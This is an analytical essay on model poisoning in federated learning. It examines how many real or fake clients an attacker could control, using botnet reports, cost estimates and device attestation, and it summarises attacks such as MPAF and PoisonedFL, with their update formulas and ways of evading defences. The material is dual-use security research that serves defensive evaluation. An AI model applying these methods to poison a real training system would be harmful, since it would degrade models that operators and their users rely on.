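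Other researchers have continued to develop attacks. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports successful targeted and untargeted attacks against newer robust rules. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which the malicious clients do not collude. *BadSampler* (2024) is more directly relevant to the sceptics' argument because its experiments follow published limits for production systems instead of assuming a very powerful attacker.

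Even a better attack needs malicious clients. When Xie and colleagues measured how earlier attacks cancelled themselves out, they used one fake client for every five genuine ones. They agree with the sceptics that compromising a large fraction of genuine clients is impractical, and rely on fake clients instead. Their work therefore undermines the sceptics' confidence in existing defences more than the sceptics' estimate of how many real phones an attacker could control.

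The main advantage of worst-case analysis is that only a mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has designed yet. The proof by Allouah and colleagues holds whatever updates malicious clients send, but it limits the slope of the model's average error at the end of training, which doesn't directly guarantee accuracy. The limit also becomes looser as clients' data become more varied. Xie and colleagues add that even a small change in a model's parameters can cause a large change in its errors.

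Aggregation rules with proven guarantees can also reduce accuracy. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR10, plain averaging reached 86.6 percent accuracy and Krum reached 46.9 percent. An operator who chose Krum for its guarantee would lose about 40 points of accuracy, roughly four times the largest loss the sceptics reported for plain averaging under attacks they consider realistic.

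## The case for judging each deployment by measurement

An operator deciding whether to accept Krum's loss of accuracy needs to know how much an attack would harm its own system. Chen and colleagues argue that the operator should measure this itself, because some backdoors still worked in their more realistic tests while others failed.

### Three gaps between research and practice

Chen and colleagues think earlier experiments exaggerate the danger because of the powers researchers give the attacker, the conditions they test in, and the way they score the results.

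Many experiments have malicious clients take part on a fixed schedule, often in several consecutive rounds, although a real server picks clients at random. Some also give the attacker the honest clients' updates from the current round. In practice, the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest phone to finish before calculating its own update, and might then miss the server's deadline. Chen and colleagues also object to experiments in which attackers multiply their updates to outweigh the honest ones, because this noticeably lowered normal accuracy in their tests and could reveal the attack.

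The usual test conditions are also simpler than those in real deployments. Researchers tend to use simple image datasets and to assume that all clients have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. But the same small batch of images takes 1.7 milliseconds to process on an iPhone 16 Pro and 3 milliseconds on a Samsung Galaxy Tab S8. A slow device may have to cut its training short, and one with a poor connection may never deliver its update.

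The usual score for a backdoor is its success rate after the last round of training. That number can mislead, because the backdoor competes with the model's main task and its success may swing widely from one round to the next. It also doesn't show how much the attack reduced the model's normal accuracy.

### Scoring the last tenth of training

To avoid relying on a single round, Chen and colleagues average the backdoor's success over the last tenth of training. Write $a_t$ for the success rate after round $t$, $T$ for the total number of rounds and $m$ for the number of rounds in the last tenth. Apart from a small correction to the number of rounds in the sums, their two measures are

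$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} a_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\left(a_t - \text{BSA}\right)^2}.$$

BSA is the average success and BSV shows how much it fluctuates. BSV is called a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. Suppose a backdoor works 90 percent of the time in half of these rounds and 10 percent of the time in the other half. Its BSA is 50 percent and its BSV is 40 percentage points. A paper that reported only the last round would give either 90 or 10 percent, depending on when training stopped.

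They calculate the average and the fluctuation of normal accuracy over the same rounds, which shows how much the attack lowers accuracy and whether an operator might notice it. For untargeted attacks, they average the attack impact in the same way.

The average is a reasonable estimate of what the attacker would gain if the operator released a model from one of these late rounds. An operator who saved several versions and released the most accurate one might do better, if accuracy dips in the rounds when the backdoor works.

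### What happened under less tidy conditions

Chen and colleagues built a simulator, TFLlib, to run these tests. It has 100 clients. In each round, the server selects 10 at random and combines their updates by plain averaging. In each test, 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 percent of the clients are malicious.

The tests use images (CIFAR10 and FEMNIST), film reviews (IMDB), news stories (AGNews), and tables of shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital records (Texas100). The model sorts the 67,330 records in Texas100 into 100 categories. Training lasts 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables.

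Each test has an ideal version, in which clients have the same mix of data, equally fast devices and equally good connections, and a practical version, in which all three vary. FEMNIST is a partial exception, because the researchers divide its data by writer in both versions.

In the ideal version, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets, whatever the malicious fraction. The practical version produced much more varied results:

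- On CIFAR10, IMDB and AGNews, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On Texas100, the edge-case attack, which uses inputs that honest clients seldom have, remained effective throughout. The three other attacks did much worse at every malicious fraction.
- On Purchase100, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) achieved high success at one malicious fraction, but normal accuracy collapsed at the same point. This attack splits its trigger into pieces and trains each malicious client on a different piece.

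An operator would probably notice the collapse on Purchase100. The edge-case attack on Texas100 is more worrying because it reduced normal accuracy only slightly, as did the stronger attacks on the two text datasets.

Even attacks with high average success often fluctuated, especially on the image and table datasets. Adding malicious clients sometimes made an attack less successful, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that a larger attacker is not always more dangerous. Chance could also explain this result, because they do not report repeating each test with different random selections, whereas Cao and Gong repeated theirs 20 times. BSV does not show how much results would vary between repeated tests, because it measures changes between rounds of the same run.

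### How far the results reach

The study is an unfinished preprint from March 2026, with a drafting note to one of its authors still in the text. TFLlib includes both untargeted attacks and backdoors, but the study omits the untargeted results because they were incomplete. Its general claim that idealised tests exaggerate poisoning therefore rests only on the backdoor results.

The preprint also omits details such as the triggers and how far each attack enlarges its updates. These details matter for model replacement, which mostly failed on Purchase100. The attack depends on scaling up the malicious update, so if the researchers applied their own rule against scaling, they removed what makes it work.

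It is also unclear which of the three gaps caused the difference between the two versions. Chen and colleagues attribute it to random selection, the small number of attackers and differences between clients. But they define the ideal and practical versions only by how data, devices and connections vary, and they plot both over the same range of malicious fractions. On that definition, the comparison tests only the effect of differences between clients, not the effect of a weaker attacker.

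Even those differences may be milder than in many real systems. The simulator divides the data using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each client a different mix. Lower values of the distribution's parameter make the mixes more uneven. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.9. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, lists other studies that use 0.5 or 0.2.

The number of attackers is a larger problem. A malicious fraction of 1 to 10 percent is 100 to 1,000 times the sceptics' limit of 0.01 percent for model poisoning, and 10 to 100 times their limit of 0.1 percent for data poisoning. A simulation with 100 clients cannot test malicious fractions between zero and 1 percent. One malicious client takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds and supplies a tenth of the updates each time, whereas one phone in a Gboard round supplies at most one of 6,500 updates.

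The simulated server also had no defence. Chen and colleagues left it undefended because most federated learning platforms rely on plain averaging, but Gboard already limits the length of updates. Their successful attacks therefore show what could happen to a small, undefended system more than to a large keyboard app. The operator of a large app may learn more from the attacks that failed, because they used far more malicious clients than the sceptics think realistic.

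### Errors in both directions

Reviews of earlier research support the claim that published results do not transfer easily, but not all of them suggest that the danger is exaggerated. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 papers that propose defences. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 papers on attacks, 19 on poisoning and 29 on extracting private data. It reports its counts for both kinds together, so they are only a rough guide to poisoning research.

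| Choice in the experiment | How common | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Clients take only one training step per round | About 40% of defence papers | Attacks look stronger |
| Main conclusions rest on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits | 30% of defence papers | Defences look stronger |
| All clients have a similar mix of data | Nearly 50% of defence papers | Defences look stronger |
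| The only attacks tested are weak ones | Almost 40% of defence papers | Defences look stronger |
| The system has 100 clients or fewer | 27 of 48 attack papers | Attacks look stronger |
| The attack faces no defence | 21 of 48 attack papers | Attacks look stronger |

Chen and colleagues made the last two choices themselves.

The choice of dataset can change whether a defense appears to work. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 20 percent of clients malicious. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 96.7 percent, which by itself would suggest that the trimmed mean works well. The same attack reduced accuracy from 82 to 65 percent on FEMNIST and from 82 to 50 percent on CIFAR10.

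Slow training has the opposite effect because it gives the attacker more rounds to do damage. In an earlier MNIST experiment, clients took one training step per round for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean from 96 to 81 percent. Khan and colleagues let clients take several steps per round and needed only 50 rounds. The same type of attack lowered accuracy by the 2 points reported above.

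That earlier experiment came from the paper on FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model after the operator has identified the malicious clients. The server stores old updates and uses them to estimate how training would have gone without the attackers, so clients repeat only some of the work. Cao and Gong, who criticised the sceptics, helped design the method. Khan and colleagues, including two of the sceptics, re-tested it. They could not obtain the original code, so they wrote their own version, which matched the published results on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images.

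Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover raised a poisoned model's accuracy on MNIST from 80 to 91 percent, 1 point below what honest clients could reach by training a new model from scratch. The gap was 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR10. FedRecover also depended on the operator correctly identifying the malicious clients. When the operator missed half of them and wrongly excluded half of the honest clients, FedRecover raised accuracy on FEMNIST only from 57 to 59 percent, compared with 82 percent for honest training.

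FedRecover worked better when clients sent corrections more often, but to work well it needed them to compute real updates in about 85 of 200 rounds. Ordinary training with honest clients reached over 81 percent accuracy in that many rounds, so FedRecover offered little benefit.

Similar data across clients can make poisoning harder or easier. It makes many robust aggregation rules more effective, because a malicious update stands out when the honest ones resemble each other. Plain averaging does not compare updates, and Chen and colleagues found that backdoors worked better under it when clients had similar data. A researcher who corrects a published result for unrealistic data therefore also has to consider which aggregation rule the server used.

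In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues extended the 2023 review to six common problems and noted that these affect attack papers too. For example, researchers may test an attack in a cross-silo system but not in a cross-device one. The study still used 20 percent malicious clients in most of its tests, to allow comparison with earlier work.

Wainakh and colleagues found at least one questionable assumption or testing problem in every paper they examined, though they stress that they do not deny that federated learning has vulnerabilities. One backdoor attack succeeded completely after one malicious client took part in one round, but the experiment assumed that no honest client had pictures with the feature the attacker used. Wainakh and colleagues argue that among millions of clients, someone probably would have such pictures. The objection is fair, though a real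 attacker could look for a feature that honest clients almost never have.

Practical problems make it hard to compare attacks. Forty of the 48 papers published no code, and *BackFed* lists implementation errors among the causes of unreliable results. Backdoor studies also differ in whether the malicious clients share a dataset and in how the server selects clients, so a higher success rate may not mean a better attack.

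### What an operator can find out

Chen and colleagues advise operators to test attacks with their own number of clients, selection rules and types of data, and to decide in advance how much accuracy loss they can accept. They also recommend watching for unusual swings or falls in accuracy during training. Such monitoring would probably have caught the distributed attack on Purchase100, but the edge-case attack on Texas100 lowered normal accuracy too little to stand out.

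An operator knows better than an academic researcher how often clients take part and how reliably they respond. It still cannot see their data, so its simulation has to use public or invented examples, and the re-tests by Khan and colleagues show how much the choice of data can affect the results. The simulation also covers only the attacks the operator thinks to try.

Smaller operators may need these tests most. Khan and colleagues also think that small and medium-sized systems built on ready-made software are easier to poison than Gboard. In 2022, Wainakh and colleagues said they knew of no deployed federated app with a smaller user base, although they thought many existing apps could adopt federated learning.

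An operator has to choose how many malicious clients to include before running any of these tests. A simulation can estimate the damage ten malicious clients would do, but it cannot show whether an attacker could obtain that many.

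## How many real devices an attacker could control

The sceptics' case depends on how many real phones an attacker could take over. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit at 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. Some of their conclusions would change if the true figures were much higher. In their own tests, model poisoning by 1 percent of clients did serious damage when the server combined updates by plain averaging.

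### Where the limits come from

For both limits, the paper cites the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* and the notes of a 2020 Google workshop on federated learning.

The survey leaves open what fraction of clients it is reasonable to assume an attacker might compromise. According to the survey, attackers may be able to poison the data of many more clients than they can take over completely. This supports a higher limit for data poisoning than for full compromise, but not 0.1 or 0.01 percent in particular.

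That leaves the workshop, which Shejwalkar and colleagues describe as a "discussion among FL experts". The limits are therefore based on expert judgement rather than a count of hijacked phones, and the paper presents them only as rough orders of magnitude. People who run such systems may have good reasons for their estimates, but outsiders can't check them. The sources are also closely connected to the paper. Kairouz co-wrote both the survey and the paper, and Google, where he and Ramage worked, held the workshop.

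### From percentages to phones

The table gives the two limits as numbers of devices, along with the 25 percent that some well-known attacks assume. It includes the smallest and largest populations that Xu and colleagues estimated for Gboard's training tasks.

| Enrolled devices | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 2,500 |
| 800,000 (smallest Gboard task) | 80 | 800 | 200,000 |
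| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| 16.6 million (largest Gboard task) | 1,660 | 16,600 | 4.15 million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 million | 250 million |

A limit of 0.01 percent allows the attacker one device in a system of 10,000 and 100,000 devices in a system of a billion. Stating the limit as a percentage makes sense if the attacker infects phones indiscriminately, because malware that has reached one phone in 10,000 will have reached roughly one in 10,000 users of any app, large or small.

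Assuming that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of clients makes less sense if the attacker picks a target, because the attacker's budget doesn't grow with the number of people who use the app. Someone with 100 phones controls 1 percent of a system with 10,000 clients, 0.01 percent of one with a million and 0.00001 percent of one with a billion. For a targeted attack, it is more useful to ask how many devices the attacker could afford.

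### Buying the phones

At the sceptics' estimate of about $25 per phone, controlling 0.01 percent of the smallest Gboard population would cost about $2,000, and 0.01 percent of the largest would cost about $41,500. An attacker who wanted 1 percent of the smallest population, 100 times the sceptics' limit, would pay about $200,000 for 8,000 phones. Controlling 25 percent of a billion devices would cost about $6.25 billion.

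The price is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could control a quarter of the devices in a very large system. But it does little to justify assuming a ceiling of 0.01 percent for a task that covers a single language or region, because a rival company could easily afford more devices than that.

The attacker would also have to strip the operating system's protections from every phone and hide the change from Android's checks. Each phone would need power and an internet connection, and would have to appear to belong to a user with the right language and region. One person could probably manage 80 phones, but 8,000 would need premises and staff. A phone bought for the attack also has no genuine user, so it resembles a fake client running on real hardware.

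### How large botnets get

Instead of buying phones, an attacker could rent or build a botnet. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that it would have to be large, go undetected and give the attacker administrative access to each device. Three recent Android botnets are easily large enough.

| Botnet | Reported size | Main devices | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Over 10 million | Internet-connected TVs and other uncertified devices | Ad fraud and other crimes |
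| Kimwolf (2025–26) | About 2 million | TV boxes | Relaying traffic, taking over accounts, knocking websites offline |
| XCPE (2026) | Over 1.3 million | TV boxes | Relaying traffic, ad fraud, stealing account details |

Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) calls BadBox 2.0 the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. Neither of the two later botnets is as big. But when Google shut down XCPE's servers in late 2026, it also acted against the servers of more than a dozen other malware families. Google estimated that this cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026).

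These sizes are approximate. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that the security lab took control of an address that infected devices contacted for instructions. About 1.83 million internet addresses connected on 4 December 2025, and 2.7 million different ones connected over three days. Home internet connections sometimes change address, so the larger figure counts some devices more than once. The lab also saw only part of the botnet. According to CyberInsider, the lab conservatively estimated more than 1.8 million devices, while Krebs on Security (2026) gives a total of more than 2 million.

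Most of the infected devices are not ordinary phones, so these numbers do not undermine the sceptics' limits, even though they are well above them. Out of a billion devices, ten million would be 1 percent, and XCPE's 1.3 million would be 0.13 percent.

### Television boxes and phones

The BadBox 2.0 devices were uncertified and ran the open-source version of Android, which lacks Google's security protections. Krebs on Security reports that two-thirds of Kimwolf's devices were TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication. The overwhelming majority of XCPE's devices were also TV boxes, and the rest included karaoke machines, advertising screens and telehealth equipment.

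An operator that trains a keyboard model on phones has little reason to enrol a TV box, and people type little on one. Most devices in these botnets therefore probably couldn't have joined a Gboard training task. They would be a bigger threat to a company that trained a model on TV boxes or other cheap household devices.

Certification is less reassuring than the BadBox case might suggest. Google blames the XCPE botnet on Videostrong, a Chinese company that manufactured many of the infected boxes. Some of these boxes were certified, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). Computertrends' *Google rozbil botnet XCPE* explains that Videostrong got round Google's required compatibility and security tests by loading the malicious code only after the customer first switched the device on. Google has since changed its approval process.

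Criminals have also reached phones in this way. *Pre-Baked Firmware Malware Hits Budget Android Devices in 150+ Countries* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found malware preinstalled on budget smartphones, in a campaign it calls Midnight Mimosa. Infected phones would be more useful than infected televisions for attacking a keyboard model, but the number of infected phones is unclear from the number of countries. Some budget phones may also be too slow or have too little memory to take part in training.

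A botnet could exceed the sceptics' limits even if only a small proportion of its devices were suitable phones, meaning phones that are enrolled in the right task and whose training the attacker can tamper with. The second condition may be much harder to meet than the first. With 10 million infected devices, an attacker would reach 0.01 percent of the smallest Gboard population if one device in 125,000 were suitable, and 0.01 percent of the largest if about one in 6,000 were. With 1.3 million devices, the figures are one in 16,250 and about one in 780.

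### Infecting a phone and altering its training

Most criminal uses of a botnet need only limited access to each device. According to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), more than 96 percent of the commands sent to Kimwolf devices turned them into relays. The operators sold the use of these relays to customers who wanted their internet traffic to appear to come from a home. Malware can relay traffic without access to the device's other apps.

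Model poisoning takes much more than infecting a device. Android normally keeps apps apart, so a malicious game can't change the model update that Gboard sends to Google. The attacker has to get past that separation, find the training code and replace the update before it leaves the phone. The number of infected devices is therefore only an upper limit on how many clients an attacker could use for model poisoning, and the real number is probably much lower.

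XCPE came closer to the necessary access. It ran with system privileges, and its operators could take live screenshots, inject keystrokes and enter commands directly. It also switched off Play Protect, Google's built-in malware scanner, by rewriting a setting. The sceptics had listed evading such scanners as one of the attacker's difficulties, and Videostrong largely avoided that difficulty by building the malware into the device.

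Even this may not have been full control. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 the operators began installing programs that exploited another security flaw to write to a protected part of the system. This suggests that their existing privileges did not let them change everything.

Keystroke injection could be more useful for data poisoning. An attacker who can enter text on many phones might be able to feed false examples to a model that learns from typing, without changing the training code. This would work only if the false text passed through the keyboard app and the app kept it for training. If it did, malware without complete control of the phones could still give an attacker more than a handful of clients.

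An infected TV box might also let the attacker reach phones in the same home. XCPE could map the network it was connected to, and Kairouz et al. mention in the 2019 survey that an attacker might alter updates on their way to the server instead of on the phone. An encrypted connection should prevent this, so the attacker would probably still have to break into the phone itself.

### Finding the right phones

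Renting a botnet may cost more than the price per device suggests, because devices that don't run the target app are useless to the attacker. In the traffic-camera example from Mozaffari and colleagues, only one device in 100 runs the app, so each useful device costs $100, four times the price of a cheap phone. The proportion would be far higher for an app as common as Gboard, but the attacker might still have to pay for many phones in the wrong language or region.

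Mozaffari and colleagues also assumed that botnet owners generally don't know which applications their devices run. But XCPE's operators copied lists of installed apps from infected devices, according to DonanımHaber's *Cihazlar Türkiye’de de satılıyor! 1,3 milyon Android cihazı botnet ağına dönüştü*. A seller with that information could offer an attacker only devices that run the targeted app.

Infections also cluster by country, which matters because Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and regions. The security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 XCPE infections between June and early October 2026, most of them in Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan. Germany, the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada had roughly 26,000 to 42,000 each. Kimwolf was disproportionately common in Brazil, India, the United States and Argentina.

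Suppose malware infects 100,000 of a billion phones, which is 0.01 percent. If the infections are spread evenly, a training task with a million phones will contain about 100 infected ones. If a fifth of the infections are in that task, it will contain 20,000, or 2 percent, which is 200 times as many even though the share across all phones is the same.

Even a country with relatively few infections could exceed the sceptics' limits. Turkey came eleventh in TrendAI's count, with 32,532 infected devices. If all had been phones enrolled in one training task, they would have made up about 4 percent of a population the size of Gboard's smallest, or 0.2 percent of one the size of its largest. The infected devices were mostly TV boxes, so these figures don't estimate the risk to Gboard, but they do show that a worldwide average is a poor guide to any one model.

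The geographic clustering of infected phones can also protect a model. An attacker who wants to damage a Japanese keyboard model gains nothing from infected phones in Brazil, however cheap they are. An attacker who doesn't care which model they damage has the most freedom, because they can target one that is trained where the infected phones are.

The 1.47 million infections in TrendAI's count were spread across only 206 device models, an average of about 7,100 devices per model. We would expect this pattern if manufacturers installed the malware, and it could be especially dangerous for a system that trains on a narrow range of products. But not every unit of a suspicious model is infected, and the security company Synthient warns that the model name alone doesn't prove an infection.

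### Keeping the attack running

The sceptics point out that once an attacker has suitable phones, it needs a team of engineers to keep its code working. The team would cost roughly the same for 80 phones as for 80,000. This expense would discourage many people from trying, but we can infer little from it about what share of the phones a determined attacker could control.

Criminals maintain complicated software when it is profitable. According to Computertrends, Videostrong worked from late 2024 to turn simple malware into a system with separate parts for communicating with its servers, loading further programs and making money. The backdoor had been in various products for several years before Google shut down the backdoor's servers. An attacker who rented such a botnet might have had plenty of time to interfere with training, but could also have lost every client at once when the servers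 were shut down.

It is harder to say what a poisoned keyboard model would be worth to an attacker, but the evidence from botnets fits the sceptics' view that access to the same devices would earn more in other ways. Kimwolf's operators mostly sold access to home internet connections. XCPE's criminal customers relayed traffic, faked advertisement views, stole account details and installed more malware. None of the uses described in these reports involved poisoning a shared model.

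However, a botnet operator can use the same devices for several purposes at once. Videostrong sold access to a number of criminal groups, and each could install its own program on the same boxes. A customer who wanted to poison a model could in principle have bought access too. The seller would have lost income only if the new activity interfered with the existing ones or attracted attention. So ordinary criminals would ignore federated learning because other crimes are more profitable, but that doesn't explain why a botnet owner would refuse to help someone else attack it.

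Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest that the attackers could change the app's behaviour directly on the phones they control, to imitate the effect of a poisoned model. This would be easier, but it would affect only those phones. Poisoning the shared model may affect everyone who uses it, which is its main attraction for a saboteur. In the largest Gboard task, 0.01 percent of the phones is 1,660, and the model they help to train serves millions.

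### Control without access to the server

The sceptics exclude an app insider who reaches a double-digit percentage of clients, because such a person could probably control the server too. This argument works well for an employee who can both release app updates and run the training, but a large company may give those jobs to different people.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for outsiders whose software is already on the phones. The sceptics themselves mention that an attacker might compromise a software component that many apps share. If the target app included that component, the attacker could run code inside the app on nearly every phone without access to the server.

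Device manufacturers can have similar reach. Videostrong had system-level access to more than a million devices without controlling Google's servers. If a streaming company trained a model mainly on one manufacturer's TV boxes, a malicious manufacturer could control most of the clients without compromising the company's server. This example is hypothetical, but the manufacturer would not need to hack individual devices or buy phones. Gboard is less exposed because its users' phones come from many manufacturers, but one maker of cheap phones could still supply a sizeable share of its users in a single country.

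## Fake clients and device attestation

The obstacles in the sceptics' argument all come from taking over real devices. An attacker who can invent clients avoids most of them. The attacker can run several Android emulators on each computer and control each one completely from the start, with no malware scanner to evade and no owner who might notice something wrong. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many participants.

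The 0.01 percent limit for model poisoning depends on phones being hard to break into, so it is of little use to an operator whose server accepts fake clients. An attacker can then enrol as many clients as its computers can run. But a fake client has no genuine data, and most earlier attacks used genuine data or other clients' updates to work out which malicious updates to send.

### An attack that needs no data

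The server sends the current model to every client it selects, including the fake ones, and Cao and Gong designed their attack, MPAF, to use nothing else. Before the attack, the attacker chooses a useless model $w'$ with the same architecture, such as one with random parameters. In round $t$, each selected fake client sends

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a large number. The part in brackets is the change that would turn the current model into the useless one. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or the server's learning rate.

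Suppose a model's single parameter is 2.00 and its value in the useless model is 0.50, a difference of −1.50. Cao and Gong normally set $\lambda$ to one million, so a fake client would send −1.5 million. In a round with one fake client and nine genuine ones, plain averaging would move the parameter by about −150,000, far past 0.50. In their experiments, one fake client for every 100 genuine ones was enough to reduce a model trained with plain averaging to guessing.

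A robust rule discards such extreme values, but the attack can still do damage. In the earlier example with ten clients, the trimmed mean dropped the malicious value at one end and, as a result, the highest honest value, 0.14, at the other. The result was 0.095 instead of the honest average of 0.10. A shortfall of 0.005 hardly matters in one round, but it adds up if the malicious clients keep pushing in the same direction. More malicious clients also make the server discard more honest values.

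Cao and Gong's main experiments had 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones, all taking part in every round. On Purchase, the dataset of shoppers' records, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points even though the trimmed mean was set using the exact number of fake clients. With 250 fake clients, the drop was 49 points. Two simpler attacks, one sending random noise and the other reversing the model's latest change, lowered accuracy by at most 4 points with 100 fake clients.

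In a test on a dataset of clothing images, applying norm bounding before the trimmed mean gave 68 percent accuracy under attack, even with the best threshold found. Without norm bounding or an attack, accuracy was 85 percent.

### Keeping the same direction

MPAF pushes each parameter from its current value toward its value in the useless model, so if one push overshoots, the next sends the parameter back. This could be one cause of the reversals that Xie and colleagues measured in more than 35 percent of parameters each round.

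Such reversals can cancel much of the movement that the pushes cause. Suppose each push moves a parameter by one unit, and the direction has a 35 percent chance of reversing after every round. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter would typically be about 43 units from where it started, compared with 1,000 units if the direction never changed. Honest updates would reduce both distances, but pushes in a constant direction can build up even after a defence has weakened them.

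Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, therefore fixes the direction at the beginning. Each fake client sends

$$\Delta_t = k_t \odot s,$$

where $s$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each parameter, that never changes. The list $k_t$ gives the size of each push, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The attacker estimates suitable sizes from how the shared model changed in the previous round, so that fake updates look more like genuine ones.

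The attacker uses a statistical test to decide whether a defence is blocking its updates. If the defence were blocking them completely, about half of the model's parameters would still move in the attacker's chosen direction by chance. In a model with a million parameters, there would be only a 1 percent chance of about 501,200 or more moving that way. If fewer than that do so over the last 50 rounds, the attacker makes its updates 30 percent smaller relative to the model's recent changes.

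Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of the clients in each round. They used five datasets, each with plain averaging and with eight defences. The attack raised the error rate by at least 15.8 percentage points in all 45 combinations. In 29 of them, the model performed about as well as random guessing or worse. The table gives some of the error rates for the Purchase dataset. FLAME is a defence that filters out unusual updates and limits the size of the rest.

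| Server's rule | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.7% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.4% | 35.1% | 53.9% |
| Norm bounding | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 11.1% | 12.1% | 73.6% |
| FLAME | 12.3% | 12.0% | 28.1% |

The two attacks differed most against Multi-Krum. MPAF added only 1 point to the error rate, because Multi-Krum can discard a whole update that looks unlike the others. PoisonedFL added more than 62 points by sending updates that looked more ordinary.

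In further tests on CIFAR10, 60 fake clients were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. That is one fake client for every 20 genuine ones, a much larger share than the sceptics consider realistic for compromised phones.

Xie and colleagues also tried to catch fake clients by looking for updates that were too similar to one another, but adding random noise to each fake update defeated this. Both this defence and the one that looks for constant directions compare a client's updates over several recent rounds. That would be difficult in a phone system because the server seldom selects the same phone twice.

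### What a few real clients add

Mozaffari and colleagues treat fake and compromised clients as two ends of a spectrum, with the mixture they proposed for the traffic cameras in the middle. In their experiments, this hybrid attacker trains an image generator on data from a few compromised clients. Its fake clients then use the generated images to compute more convincing malicious updates.

The table compares the three kinds of attacker on CIFAR10. The server uses norm bounding, and the attacker controls about 10 percent of all clients.

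| Attacker | Compromised clients | Fake clients | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78.86% | – |
| Fake clients only | 0 | 112 | 52.52% | $112 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 106 | 44.79% | $500 |
| Compromised clients only | 100 | 0 | 41.73% | $10,000 |

The costs assume, as in the traffic-camera example, that each hijacked device costs $1 and that 1 percent of them have the target application. Using 100 compromised clients instead of the hybrid would cost an attacker $9,500 more and lower accuracy by about 3 more points.

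Real data may not explain the whole difference between the first two attackers. The attacker with only fake clients used MPAF, while the other two used Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's stronger 2021 attack, adapted to the server's aggregation rule.

The hybrid's advantage was much larger against Multi-Krum. Fake clients alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but adding five compromised clients increased the drop to 47.8 points. When the fake clients copied the five clients' pictures instead of using the image generator, accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, because their updates were too similar to one another. PoisonedFL also defeated Multi-Krum without any real data, though with a larger share of fake clients, so an attacker may not need to compromise any real clients.

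The damage depends at least as much on the dataset as on the kind of attacker. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, with the same norm bound and malicious fraction, the three attacks lowered accuracy by only 2.5, 3.5 and 4.9 points. The CIFAR10 results are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much damage an attacker could do to another system with $112.

The fake clients in this cost estimate are hijacked devices rather than emulators. Because they are real hardware, they are more likely to pass a check designed to keep emulators out.

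### How a server checks a device

A server could require clients to log in, but Google wanted people to take part anonymously. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes Google's system, which had already trained models for a phone keyboard. The server instead relies on attestation, which does not reveal who owns the device.

On a recent Android phone, the process works roughly as follows:

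1. The phone holds a secret key from Google in a protected part of its hardware.
2. When the phone starts, it checks its operating system. It records whether the manufacturer approved that system and whether the bootloader, the program that loads it, is locked.
3. When the app wants to prove itself to the operator's server, it requests a check. The request includes a value tied to that occasion, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
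4. The hardware signs a statement about the phone's condition with the secret key. Google checks the statement and the identity of the app, then issues a verdict.
5. The app passes the verdict to the operator's server. The server confirms that the verdict is authentic and matches the request, then decides whether to accept the client.

Apple's equivalent is App Attest. The app creates a key in the device's security chip, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The app then signs its requests with that key.

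An ordinary emulator cannot complete Android's attestation process because it has no hardware key from Google, which is a serious problem for the claim that fake clients could easily attack Gboard. Xie and colleagues use Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that an attacker could enter with emulators on a laptop, but Bonawitz and colleagues had described Google's attestation five years earlier. Cao and Gong do not discuss attestation. Their experiments, and those of Xie and colleagues, are good evidence of what fake clients could do once a server had accepted them, but not that a server with device checks would accept them.

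The sceptics had assumed that production systems keep fake clients out, and Bonawitz and colleagues confirm that at least one operator tried to. But their paper describes the check in a single paragraph and gives no figures for how many devices it rejects or how many fake ones get through.

### What a successful check leaves open

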